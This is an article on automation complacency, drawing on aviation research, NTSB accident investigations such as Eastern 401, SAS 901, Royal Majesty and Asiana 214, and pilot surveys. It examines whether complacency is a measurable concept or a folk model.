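# Automation complacency: what aviation research found and what it implies for AI-assisted decisions

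## How cockpit automation raised the question of complacency

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than some standard requires, so that its failures are noticed late or not at all. The idea comes from aviation. Airline pilots handed more and more of their work to machines during the 1970s, and by the end of the decade trainers, accident investigators and psychologists suspected that some crews had stopped monitoring them closely. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether complacency is a measurable habit, a state of mind, or a way of assigning blame after an accident. The disagreement now extends to people who take advice from AI systems.

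### The airliner cockpit in 1980

An autopilot steered the aircraft, and in navigation mode it followed a track between checkpoints whose coordinates the crew had entered before departure. An autothrottle set the engine power, and the altitude preselect levelled the aircraft at a height the crew had chosen. These systems did part of the flying while the pilots watched and stepped in if something went wrong, an arrangement known as supervisory control.

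The ground proximity warning system (GPWS) is a decision aid, a system that alerts, diagnoses or recommends while a person makes the decision. It sounds an alarm when the aircraft sinks too fast, closes on rising ground, or nears the runway with its landing gear or flaps in the wrong position. It does not control the aircraft, so the pilots decide how to respond.

*Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), by Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA's Ames Research Center, named three forces behind airlines' interest in cockpit automation. Cheap microprocessors made automation feasible, though Wiener and Curry saw technology as an aid rather than a goal in itself. Safety was a goal, since reports attributed more than half of aircraft accidents to human error. The third force was money, mostly the cost of fuel. Jet fuel sold for about 38 cents a gallon in 1978 and 70 cents at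 the end of 1979, and forecasters expected it to pass a dollar by the end of 1980. At one major American carrier, a 3% saving in fuel could raise profits by 23%, and Wiener and Curry thought automation in the cockpit and in air traffic control could easily save that much.

Congress had required the ground proximity warning system (GPWS) in 1974, and Wiener and Curry reported a dramatic fall since then in accidents where aircraft struck terrain, both in the United States and worldwide. Pilots still complained about the system. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, reprinted one captain's account of an approach to San Francisco with flaps that would not extend. He deliberately steepened the descent, which set off an alarm so loud that the crew could not hear each other or the tower. He landed safely. He called the system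 an immense benefit, but added that several conditions could trigger the same command to pull up, so a pilot had to guess which one it was, and that a few malfunctions were enough to make him doubt the system.

### Whether to automate, once it is possible

Wiener and Curry's central claim was that engineers could now automate almost any cockpit function, so the question had become whether to do so. They suspected that flight-deck automation had already passed the point where more of it made flying safer.

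Wiener and Curry accepted the common views of the time that machines are very good at moment-to-moment control but need a flexible human in reserve for breakdowns, and that humans are poor at monitoring and likely to miss rare signals. They rejected the conclusion designers drew from these views, that automation could remove human error from the system. They argued that when a machine takes over a task, people still have to set it up, watch it, interpret its alarms and recover when it fails, and they can err at each of these.

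Their sharpest example was a crash in March 1979. A Swift Aire Lines Nord 262 had just left Los Angeles when the autofeather on its right engine activated. Autofeather is a device that senses a loss of power and turns the propeller blades edge-on to the airflow, to keep a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. The right engine had not lost power, but a hose in the sensing mechanism had broken. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was working, and people died when the aircraft came down in the Pacific. The accident also illustrates reliability, the proportion of the time that automation does its task correctly, because investigators found that unwanted feathering was not unusual on this type of aircraft.

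Two other cases in the paper show two kinds of error that later research would study separately. The first is an omission error, in which people fail to act on a problem because the automation did not alert them to it. The altitude preselect malfunctioned, the pilots did not notice, and the aircraft descended well below the height they had set. The second is a commission error, in which people follow automated advice that is wrong. At Denver in November 1976, a Texas International DC-9 had reached about 150 knots on its takeoff run when the control column began to shake, the signal for an imminent stall. Although airspeed and pitch were normal, the crew abandoned the takeoff and ran off the end of the runway, with severe damage and some injuries.

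Verification means checking independent information to tell whether the automation is right. The crew could do this by looking at the instruments that showed normal airspeed and pitch, but they had only a split second. Both pilots had met false stall warnings on takeoff before, but Wiener and Curry judged that they probably had little choice but to treat this one as real. So a commission error can happen without any slackness.

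Such cases show that automated equipment creates new ways to fail, but not that automation had gone too far. They cannot show that the new failures outnumber the old ones it prevents, and the record of the ground proximity warning system (GPWS) suggested the opposite. "Flight-Deck Automation: Promises and Problems" warned that several of the incident reports were too brief to separate faulty hardware from faulty set-up or mistaken expectations. It did not call for a halt to automation, but it urged designers and airlines to proceed carefully and to watch for signs of problems in training and in service.

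### A diagram and a letter

Wiener and Curry pointed out that cockpit automation includes warning systems, though people usually take the term to mean autopilots and similar controls, because a warning system does monitoring that a person would otherwise do. They drew a diagram with two axes. The horizontal axis runs from manual to automatic control, with the person increasingly monitoring the computer. The vertical axis runs from manual to automatic monitoring, with the computer increasingly monitoring the person. A pilot who flies by hand and scans the instruments unaided is at the lower left. An automatic landing in which the pilots keep their hands off and only watch is at the extreme lower right. Adding warning systems moves a cockpit upward, whether a pilot or the autopilot is flying.

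Each axis is a matter of degree. Researchers use "level of automation" to mean how much of a task the machine does, from presenting information to choosing and carrying out an action. Wiener and Curry gave the example of a flight that has to divert. A computer might list the possible airports with their weather and runway lengths, or it might recommend one. Wiener and Curry expected the captain to still make the decision, partly because of legal liability and the cost of the software.

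On the diagram, they also listed high workload and fatigue as hazards of manual operation, and boredom, complacency and erosion of competence as hazards of automation. The diagram has no scale and is not based on measurements, so it is best read as a statement of what they feared.

Their most direct evidence of complacency was a letter from an airline's flight training manager. First officers at his airline who flew the Lockheed L-1011, a highly automated wide-body jet, could become captains on the older Boeing 707, which had much less automation. He reported that good, conscientious first officers with as little as eight or nine months on the L-1011 showed "inactivity or complacency" when they came back to the 707 for command training. The airline doubled their en route training time.

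The letter is suggestive, and the airline took the problem seriously enough to pay for extra training. But instructors can only infer complacency from the inactivity they see. Pilots whose manual skills had faded might look just as passive, and Wiener and Curry printed the letter directly after reporting that trainers had noticed such skill losses among heavy users of automation. The letter also does not compare these first officers with colleagues who had spent the same months on a less automated aircraft.

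Wiener and Curry also gave an explanation of poor monitoring that does not depend on a change in attitude. They observed that pilots tend to do one demanding thing at a time, and that monitoring usually comes second to tasks that events force on them. Many things competed for their attention. A Boeing 747 had 455 separate warnings and caution alerts, compared with 188 on a 707. Distraction of this kind played a part in the 1972 Eastern Air Lines crash near Miami, which they also discussed. When a crew misses a failure, the evidence left behind is much the same whether the crew was busy or had stopped worrying.

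### The questions that followed

Wiener and Curry turned their worries into questions that research could answer. Those that concern monitoring are these:

- Does a person detect failures better or worse as a monitor than as the one actively in control?
- Is there a warm-up delay when someone passes from monitoring to flying?
- Does automation lull people into low alertness, or does it leave them alert but easily distracted by unimportant events?
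- Does monitoring a complex system get worse with time on watch, and if so, is the loss one of perception, of reasoning, or of the threshold at which people report a problem?
- When do pilots rely on a warning system as their primary source and no longer as a backup, and when do they check whether an alarm is valid?
- If designers build warning systems that suppress false alarms and rank the rest, will the logic become too complex for anyone to check?

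The fourth question arose because people in most laboratory studies of vigilance had only to detect something simple, such as a light, whereas monitoring in a cockpit involves reasoning. Wiener and Curry gave the example of an aircraft 100 miles from its destination, flying at 200 miles an hour and burning 100 gallons an hour, with 40 gallons left. Every instrument may be working perfectly, but the flight needs 50 gallons, and only a pilot who does the sum will know that the aircraft cannot get there.

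Wiener and Curry also asked how reliability affects people's ability to handle equipment failures, and offered a conjecture. If equipment is very unreliable, people expect it to fail and become adept at coping. If it is very reliable, they seldom need to detect a failure. An intermediate level "may be quite insidious", because the equipment seems highly reliable and people are unable to handle the failure when it comes.

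Some invented numbers make the reasoning easier to assess. Over 1,000 uses, a device that works half the time fails 500 times, and if its wary users miss 1% of the failures, they miss 5. A device that works 90% of the time fails 100 times, and if its users miss 20% of the failures, they miss 20. A device that works 99.9% of the time fails once, and if its users have an 80% chance of missing that failure, the expected number missed is 0.8. The total is highest at intermediate reliability because failures become rarer as reliability rises, but users become more likely to miss each one. By the same reasoning, a single failure is most dangerous when the device is most reliable, because users then have the least reason to expect it. Intermediate reliability is therefore worst only for the total number of missed failures, and only if vigilance declines in roughly this way. Later experiments examined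 this by measuring how often people catch failures at different levels of reliability.

NASA and the industry extended the list at a joint workshop on whether functions once done by hand should always be automated. *Human Factors of Flight-deck Automation* (Boehm-Davis, Curry and colleagues, 1981) presents the research questions that came out of it.

### Whose failure is it?

The best-known theoretical statement of the problem is "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She wrote about automated systems in general, with the process industries particularly in mind. In a 2017 tribute with the same main title, Barry Strauch, formerly of the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains that Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect. Designers automate to remove an unreliable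 human, but they leave that human to handle whatever they could not foresee or automate. As a result, a more advanced system may depend more on its operator.

Several other ironies follow from this one. Operators who take over in an emergency must use skills that automation has kept them from practising, and they must do so after a malfunction, with little recent knowledge of the state of the plant. Visual monitoring deteriorates after about half an hour, so designers add alarms, but then somebody has to notice if the alarms fail. The operator must also judge whether a system is working properly, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than he can. Bainbridge wrote that the person monitoring a decision-making computer "has been given an impossible task". She proposed regular spells of manual control, or simulator practice where that was not feasible, but conceded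 that operators cannot practise for faults nobody has foreseen.

Strauch notes that Wiener and Curry had raised much of this three years earlier, though they mixed the broad concerns with specific ones such as mistyped entries. Bainbridge's paper matters for the charge of complacency because it shifts blame from the operator to the design. If no one can sustain the monitoring that a design requires, a lapse is weak evidence about the operator's character. Her argument was theoretical, though, and it does not settle how much monitoring people can keep up, or whether some do markedly better than others in the same job.

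In a 1997 review, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined the use of automation as voluntarily switching it on or off, and distinguished three ways things go wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. It includes complacency and automation bias, the habit of relying on an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing other available information. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, commonly because of false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks were not automated. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

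False alarms are hard to avoid when the danger is rare, a point that Parasuraman and Riley thought designers often overlooked. Suppose that one approach in 10,000 is on course to crash into the ground, and that a warning system catches every such case but also sounds on 1% of safe approaches. It will then give about 100 false alarms for each real one. A pilot who learns to discount the alarm is responding sensibly to those odds, but will be wrong when the danger is real. Advice to trust the automation less can therefore reduce misuse but risks causing disuse.

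Real events can be hard to sort into these classes. In 1978 the captain of an Allegheny Airlines jet landed at Rochester 61 knots too fast and overran the runway after the GPWS had sounded three times on the approach. Wiener and Curry filed the case under failure to heed an alarm, which looks like disuse. But the official investigation found that the captain was completely unaware of his speed or rate of descent, and it is hard to tell whether he dismissed the warnings or never registered them.

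### Defining complacency

The term was in official use before this theory. In April 1976 NASA opened its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects voluntary, confidential hazard reports from pilots, controllers and others. Billings and colleagues counted 1,464 reports in the first three months, and already named automation as a source of problems whose seriousness people might not fully understand. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey credit the same group with the definition of complacency that ASRS adopted. It defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that a system is in a satisfactory state.

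That sentence combines a feeling, a belief and a possible behaviour, and someone reading an incident report can't directly observe any of them. In 1981 Wiener complained that such definitions were too vague to use, and in the title of a seminar paper he asked whether the term was useful for air safety. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, reproduces an account from that paper in which experience, training and knowledge all contribute to complacency. These should prevent accidents, and if they also cause complacency, an investigator could apply the word to almost any competent crew that made a mistake.

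The complaint persists. According to SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online aviation safety encyclopedia, some critics regard the term as a folk model, which gives an illusion of understanding because it replaces one big word with another instead of breaking the phenomenon into smaller parts. But ASRS still tells its readers that many of the reports it receives suggest complacency as a significant factor.

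Parasuraman and Manzey avoided the vagueness by defining complacency without reference to feelings. Their working definition has three parts: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person checks it less often than some standard or optimum requires, and the shortfall has an observable effect on the system's performance. Researchers can test each part, at least in principle, without knowing whether the operator felt satisfied.

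The evidence from 1980 shows that the definition is stricter than it looks. The first officers in the training manager's letter were passive, but their aircraft had little automation to monitor, so their case fails the first part. The case of the crew whose altitude preselect malfunctioned meets the first and third parts, because they were supervising an automatic device and the aircraft went well below its intended height. Whether it meets the second part is unknown, since no one recorded how often those pilots looked at the altimeter or had worked out how often a careful pilot would have looked.

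## What accident and incident reports can show

An accident investigation can recover far more about a crew's last minutes than Wiener and Curry could learn from a brief incident report. Flight recorders store control movements, cockpit microphones record speech, and survivors testify. In four cases investigated by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the instruments showed that something was wrong, but the crew acted too late. The reports establish the sequence of events in detail but give much weaker evidence of where people were looking and what they believed, and a charge of complacency depends on both.

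### Eastern Air Lines 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 was approaching Miami when the green light that confirms a locked nose wheel did not come on. The crew broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and headed west over the Everglades. The captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot, and both men turned their attention to the light. The first officer removed its lens assembly and jammed it while putting it back. The captain sent the second officer to a bay below the cockpit to check the nose gear by eye. About eight minutes after the crew first reported the problem, the aircraft hit the ground, with nothing wrong with it except two burned-out bulbs in the light. Of the 176 people aboard, 99 died in the accident and two died later of their injuries.

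In *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. L-1011, N310EA* (1973), the NTSB traced the start of the descent to a change of autopilot mode. A push of 15 or 20 pounds on the control wheel, depending on which of two computers was working, released the altitude hold function but left the autopilot on. In the resulting mode, called control wheel steering, the autopilot kept the aircraft's attitude steady and responded to light pressure on the wheel, but it did not hold altitude. No disconnect warning appeared. One light went out, and so did the letters "ALT" on the pilots' panels. The recorder showed a small downward jolt 288 seconds before impact, just as the captain was speaking to the second officer, and the NTSB thought the captain might have pushed the wheel as he turned. Wiener and Curry later wrote that the autopilot had disengaged, but it was still on and working normally.

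The recorder also showed several reductions in engine power, beginning 160 seconds before impact. The NTSB believed that one or both pilots made them deliberately to correct the airspeed, probably without looking at the other instruments. Because altitude hold had been released, reducing power made the aircraft descend.

The altimeters and vertical speed indicators showed that descent throughout. A half-second chord sounded 94 seconds before impact, when the aircraft was 250 feet below its selected altitude, and nobody remarked on it. A controller in Miami saw 900 feet on his display and asked how things were coming along, but the crew replied only that they wanted to turn back. Seven seconds before impact, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude."

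The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes of flight, because the landing gear light had distracted them. It also warned that crews rely more on automatic equipment as it becomes more reliable, and supervise it less when pressing tasks compete for their attention. Pilots had testified that they depended on the autopilot more than its designers had anticipated.

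That testimony supports a claim about pilots in general, but the findings on this crew partly concern other problems. The captain had not made sure that one pilot was watching the flight path, and the crew did not know how light a push would change the aircraft's attitude in control wheel steering. Eastern's procedures did not allow pilots to use that mode, so they had little chance to learn how it behaved.

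A Pan American 707 had nearly crashed in a similar way over the Atlantic in 1959. Its autopilot disengaged while the captain was in the cabin, the copilot did not notice, and the jet lost about 30,000 feet before the captain returned to his seat and regained control. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which investigated American air accidents at the time, blamed the copilot's inattention to his instruments. The 707 had started from cruising height, while the L-1011 had started from 2,000 feet. How serious a lapse looks afterwards therefore depends partly on how much height was available for recovery, which is unrelated to how attentive the crew was.

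### A faulty autothrottle at New York

On 28 February 1984, Scandinavian Airlines System (SAS) Flight 901, a DC-10, was landing at New York's Kennedy airport in drizzle and low cloud. The autothrottle was controlling its speed, which the crew had set to 168 knots. As the aircraft descended through about 800 feet, the autothrottle added unneeded power, and the speed rose to nearly 40 knots above the selected value. The aircraft touched down about 4,700 feet along an 8,400-foot runway, ran off the end and stopped with its nose in a tidal waterway. All 177 people aboard got out, a few with minor injuries.

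The pilots had good reason to suspect that the autothrottle was holding too high a speed. In *Scandinavian Airlines System Flight 901* (1984), the NTSB found that it had done so repeatedly in the days before the accident. It had malfunctioned on this crew's previous leg, and they knew that nobody had repaired it since. The airspeed indicators and a fast-slow scale beside each pilot's attitude display showed the excess speed. The aircraft was also descending at 1,640 feet a minute, about twice the normal rate.

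SAS procedures required the pilot who was not flying to call out "not stabilized" at 1,000 feet if the speed was wrong, and "not stabilized, pull up" at 500 feet. The aircraft was doing about 190 knots at both points, and nobody made either call. At about 150 feet, the captain did say that the speed was high. He considered going around, but he had confidence in his first officer, the weather was getting worse, and he expected a delay before a second attempt.

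The NTSB found conclusive evidence that the autothrottle was faulty, but declined to name the malfunction as a cause because pilots are supposed to monitor such a system and can override it. The probable cause included the crew's disregard of speed procedures, the decision to continue the landing, and overreliance on the autothrottle. The NTSB thought the crew's performance was either aberrant or a sign of a tendency "to be complacent and overrely on automated systems". One approach is not enough evidence to tell which. The captain had more than five years of good experience with autothrottles, and ten hours had passed since the latest malfunction, so habit is a believable explanation. The NTSB also blamed poor crew coordination, which it thought more likely when the first officer was flying.

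The NTSB cited Wiener and Curry's conjecture about equipment of intermediate reliability to explain the lapse, and listed the Eastern crash as part of its evidence that people monitor poorly. Wiener and Curry had drawn their own examples from NTSB reports. Investigators and theorists can cite each other for support in this way without anyone having tested the theory. The conjecture also does not fit this case well, because the crew knew that the aircraft's autothrottle had recently been unreliable.

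SAS pilots had been discussing complacency for years before the accident. The NTSB reprinted "The Automatic Complacency", a 1976 paper in which an SAS captain described complacency as normal and argued that pilots needed strong incentives to keep up the tedious monitoring of equipment that nearly always worked. After the accident, SAS said it would reprint articles on the subject and restrict the use of control wheel steering during landings.

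### The *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal near Nantucket. Its officers thought the ship was about 17 miles from there. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The autopilot steered the ship along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. When the receiver had no satellite data, it switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's speed and heading and becomes less accurate as wind and current push the ship off course. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the receiver signaled the switch only with a one-second chirp and the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen. It could also trigger an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The makers of the autopilot said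 they had been told that a Loran-C set, which takes positions from radio stations on land, would back up the GPS. Nobody had told them that the receiver would switch to dead reckoning.

All the watch officers said they had not seen the two abbreviations, though they knew what the abbreviations meant. They had plenty of other evidence that the GPS position was wrong. The Loran-C receiver was on the bridge, and after the grounding it showed the ship's true position. The chief officer testified that he had compared the Loran-C and GPS positions at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with an error of at least 15 miles at 10:25 that night. Later in the evening, lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but did not act on it.

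The captain telephoned the bridge, visited it several times and asked repeatedly about the buoys that marked the route, but the paper chart and radar map he used to check the ship's progress both took their positions from the GPS. The chief officer had identified the first buoy from a radar target that appeared where the GPS led him to expect one, and glare kept him from confirming it by eye. The second officer said he had seen the next buoy when he had not. He explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Counting how often the crew looked at the displays would have made them seem fairly vigilant, but few of their checks were independent of the GPS receiver that had failed.

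The NTSB's probable cause included the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's failure to train them properly, the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. The evidence for overreliance is stronger here than in the Eastern case, because the second officer explained why he reported a buoy he had not seen. Even so, he had joined the company on 1 May, and none of the four officers had previously served on a ship with an integrated bridge.

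Later writers disagreed about how much to blame the automation. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* criticised the NTSB for focusing on it almost to the exclusion of basic seamanship, and noted that the crew had left the depth alarm set at zero when leaving Bermuda, so it could not warn them. Margareta Lützhöft and Sidney Dekker, in *On Your Watch* (2002), used the same grounding to argue that computerisation had created new ways for things to go wrong, and asked how designers could make automated systems work better with the people using them.

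### Asiana 214: too much trust, or the wrong mode?

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. During the approach, the pilot flying moved the throttles to idle to correct an unexpected climb. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controlled the speed.

The crew missed a second chance to restore speed control shortly afterwards. Each pilot has a flight director, which displays steering guidance. With the autopilot off, having both flight directors off at the same time would have returned the autothrottle to its speed mode. The NTSB's presentation of its findings shows that the crew never did this. Pilots had an informal habit of switching them off and on again, but the 777's manuals did not mention it. The aircraft sank through the normal glidepath at about 500 feet with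 the throttles still at idle, and nobody made the callouts due at that height. At 90 feet the speed was 110 knots. The monitoring pilot called "speed" and added power, but it was too late.

In *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), the NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's mismanagement of the descent, unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and late decision to go around. It found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training also contributed, because they described the automation's complexities inadequately. This made a mode error more likely, in which a crew acts as though a system were in a different mode from the one it is in.

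The NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, combined the two explanations. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Mismanaged approach, airspeed, misunderstanding of complex avionics* (2014) quotes him saying the crew "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted". Asiana put more weight on the design. According to GBH's *NTSB Too Much Technology Too Little Training Caused Asiana Crash* (2014), the airline argued that the pilots reasonably believed the automatic throttle would keep them fast enough, and that Boeing should have designed it to maintain speed even in HOLD.

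These explanations can both be true, because they cover different parts of the accident. A misunderstanding of HOLD explains why the crew left the throttles at idle. It does not fully explain why they missed the falling airspeed, since the indicator showed it whatever mode they thought the autothrottle was in. But a pilot who believes the autothrottle is controlling the airspeed has a reason to check it less often, so the misunderstanding may have led the crew to monitor it less closely.

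Better manuals or a different design should prevent most repeats if the misunderstanding was the main cause, but they would help only until the next unexpected failure if the crew would have neglected the airspeed anyway. No one can tell which is true from a single accident, because no one can rerun the approach with pilots who understood the mode. The same doubt applies to Eastern 401, whose crew also misunderstood what their autopilot would do after a light push on the wheel.

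### Incident databases

Incident reports are far more numerous than accident reports, and they include cases that ended harmlessly. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has used a code for complacency, so an analyst reading a pilot's account could mark complacency as a factor. Researchers can count the coded cases, but the count depends on how the analyst interpreted each account.

An analyst could fairly code one ASRS report as complacency, as a mode error, or as both. In it, a crew climbing towards 41,000 feet found at about 35,000 that their speed had dropped below 180 knots, and the stall warning went off before they recovered. The pilot had believed the autopilot was holding the speed, but concluded afterwards that it must have been holding the rate of climb. He also said that checking the instruments continuously would have revealed the problem earlier. The NTSB cited the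 incident in the SAS report as evidence that people monitor poorly, along with a similar case from 1979 in which an Aeromexico DC-10 stalled over Luxembourg and lost about 11,000 feet.

In *Flight Deck Automation Issues* (1999), Ken Funk and colleagues compiled evidence on problems with automated aircraft, including accident and incident reports, and ranked complacency among the top five contributing factors. The ranking shows that the concern was based on more than a few famous crashes. It is weaker evidence of how often complacency causes harm, because a factor can rank highly when many investigators and analysts expect to find it. Reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) are also voluntary, and pilots cannot report lapses they never noticed.

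Accident investigators also use complacency as a category outside automation. Aerossurance describes a review by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch of accidents and near misses among track workers since 2005. "Complacency and over familiarity" was the most common classification, appearing in 75% of cases. Aerossurance warns that such figures depend on coders using the categories consistently, and that "complacency" may have been a convenient label. It also reports safety writer Gareth Lock's complaint that a widely used scheme for classifying human error lists complacency without defining it.

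### Hindsight and the missing flights

Investigators work backwards from the crash, so they know which instrument mattered, but the Eastern crew did not know this during the flight. The danger they saw was that the nose wheel might collapse on landing, and they thought they had already taken care of the altitude. An investigator can show that the altimeter contained the crucial information, but not how important it seemed to the crew beforehand.

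Hindsight can also lead to uneven judgements. The Miami controller saw 900 feet on his screen and accepted a vague reply from the crew as reassurance. The NTSB explained this by his equipment, which was known to show wrong altitudes for up to three sweeps of the radar, and by his workload, which included five other flights. That is a sympathetic account of someone who wrongly assumed all was well, and investigators could describe many crews in the same way.

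A larger problem is that nobody counts the flights on which crews monitored just as lightly and landed safely. Suppose, for illustration, that crews had been monitoring lightly in 80% of accidents. If crews monitor lightly on 20% of all flights, then light monitoring makes an accident 16 times as likely. If they do so on 80% of all flights, light monitoring makes no difference to the risk. Accident reports can provide at most the share of accidents that involved light monitoring, and that share will always be close to 100% for crashes that happen only when a crew misses something.

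The SAS case provides a little evidence about flights that didn't end in accidents. On at least two earlier days, crews of the same aircraft noticed that the autothrottle was holding 20 to 30 knots too much speed and recorded it in the log for the mechanics. So pilots could catch the fault in normal service. But a crew that missed a mild excess and landed without trouble would have left no entry.

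Finally, investigators often infer that a crew was not monitoring closely because it missed the problem. Without other evidence of complacency, using complacency to explain the miss is circular.

### Is complacency a folk model?

Sidney Dekker and David Woods, in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), and Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), criticized complacency as a folk model mainly because of this circularity. SKYbrary adds that a folk model is hard to prove wrong, because it specifies nothing an observer could look for, and that it spreads easily, because a loosely defined term fits almost any lapse.

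Some critics also argue that to call a person complacent, an investigator must show that the person checked an instrument less often than was optimal, and the optimal rate is very hard to establish. A missed signal doesn't prove this, because people can look at a display and fail to detect a change in it. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000), whom Aerossurance quotes, also argued that the word "complacency" is unfair to operators because it blames them for behaviour that poor system design may have caused.

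Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They argued that researchers can measure the conditions and effects of complacency, and cited laboratory work in which people with other tasks to do caught fewer failures of reliable automation. If they are right, complacency refers to things an observer can look for, and an experiment could prove the concept wrong.

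Eastern 401 is a good case for testing both positions. The critics can point out that the NTSB explained the crash without using the word complacency, citing a mode change with few outward signs, a brief alert, a problem that absorbed both pilots, and a captain who assigned nobody to watch the flight path. Calling the crew complacent as well would not help an airline decide what else to change. The recorder data also provide some evidence that the crew had not simply stopped checking. The aircraft first lost 100 feet, and about 30 seconds later, as the crew turned to a new heading, the nose came up and stopped the loss. Someone also seems to have been watching the airspeed closely enough to adjust the power.

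The defenders can answer that the case fits Parasuraman and Manzey's working definition fairly well. The pilots were supervising an autopilot, and their failure to do so properly had an obvious effect. Company training required one pilot to monitor the aircraft's progress at all times, so their monitoring can be judged against that standard without calculating an ideal sampling rate. The altitude was off by at least 250 feet for the last 94 seconds, and nobody corrected it. The circumstances also match those in the experiments, because pilots were used to relying on the autopilot and another task demanded attention.

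This answer supports the concept of complacency better than it supports the verdict on the crew. Experiments can show that such circumstances make missed failures more common across many people, but not that trust in the autopilot caused this particular miss. An urgent problem can draw pilots away from their instruments whether or not they trust the automation. In the SAS report, the NTSB argued that without an autopilot one of the Eastern pilots would have had to fly, and the crash would not have happened. That is plausible, but it shows only that the autopilot left both pilots free to work on the light. The critics therefore have the stronger argument about Eastern 401, while the defence of complacency as a general tendency depends on the experiments.

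Later writers on investigation have looked for an alternative to the concept of complacency. In a 2012 conference paper that Aerossurance summarises, the safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones found little scientific agreement on what complacency is. She proposed that investigators instead ask whether people perceived the risk and, if so, whether they were willing to accept it. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch considered her approach in a study of ten near misses in 2015, and judged that a more appropriate perception of risk might have prevented five of them.

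The new terms focus investigators on beliefs they can ask people about, although investigators still decide with hindsight, after a near miss, which perception was appropriate. In one of the cases, near Doncaster, a track team walked back from its work site without asking for trains to be stopped, and nothing happened. After lunch they did it again, and a train nearly hit them. The team agreed that they had been complacent and explained that the first walk had led them to assume the second would be safe.

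## What pilots report and how they watch their instruments

The track workers near Doncaster called themselves complacent after a train nearly hit them. Pilots also use the word, but mostly about their profession in general. In 1981 Wiener cited a survey of 100 experienced captains, more than half of whom named complacency as a leading factor in accidents.

Those captains' opinion has some value because they had spent years flying with other pilots and had probably seen lapses that investigators never heard about. But few captains ever have an accident, so many of them may have been repeating what they had read in accident reports or heard in training. If so, adding their opinions to the reports counts some of the same evidence twice. The captains may also have meant different things by "complacency", such as skipping checklists or, in a first officer, no longer watching the autopilot.

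### Surveys of crews on automated aircraft

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) describes a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines. The 757 has a flight management computer that can guide the aircraft from shortly after takeoff until it has landed. The crews rated their agreement with 36 statements on a five-point scale. They were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight. In a conference paper, *Human factors of the high technology cockpit* (1990), Wiener added that many pilots were concerned that complacency might affect their performance, but he gave no figure.

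Hutchins, Holder and Hayward (1999), in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, gave 15 of Wiener's statements to pilots of the 757 and its sister aircraft, the 767, at another large American airline. They added a statement about the flight mode annunciator, the display that names the autopilot's current mode. They sent out 2,909 surveys and got back 562 usable ones. The pilots who replied had flown nearly 12,000 hours on average, about 2,700 of them on the 757 or 767.

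None of the 16 statements mentioned complacency, but several covered things a complacent pilot might neglect. In the table, 1 means strong disagreement, 3 is neutral and 5 means strong agreement.

| Statement (shortened) | Average answer | Pattern of answers |
|---|---|---|
| I always know which mode the autopilot is in | 3.72 | Very slightly two-peaked |
| I always consult the mode annunciator | 3.61 | Very slightly two-peaked |
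| Too much automation may cost me my flying skills | 3.43 | Slightly two-peaked |
| The automation still surprises me | 3.37 | Slightly two-peaked |
| There are still modes and features I don't understand | 2.48 | Strongly two-peaked |
| It is easier to miss an assigned altitude in an automated aircraft | 2.27 | Single-peaked |

On average, the pilots agreed both that they always knew which mode the automation was in and that it still surprised them. These two answers had the strongest negative correlation in the survey, so pilots who agreed more strongly with one statement tended to agree less with the other, though many may have agreed with both. A pilot who is sure of the mode has less reason to check the annunciator, and a questionnaire cannot show whether the pilot is right.

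Hutchins and colleagues suspected that some pilots would describe what they were supposed to do with the annunciator instead of what they did, but could not tell how many had done so. Several pilots admitted that they did not always consult it, and wrote in the margin that they knew they should.

Pilots with more hours on automated aircraft were more comfortable with automation. They reported fewer surprises and fewer modes they didn't understand, and they were more confident that they knew the current mode. Total flying hours showed no such correlations. Hutchins and colleagues inferred that pilots learn much of what they know about automation after they leave the training center. That is reasonable, but the same correlations would appear if pilots grew complacent with experience on automated aircraft and stopped noticing small surprises. Only a record of what these pilots did in the cockpit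 could distinguish the two explanations.

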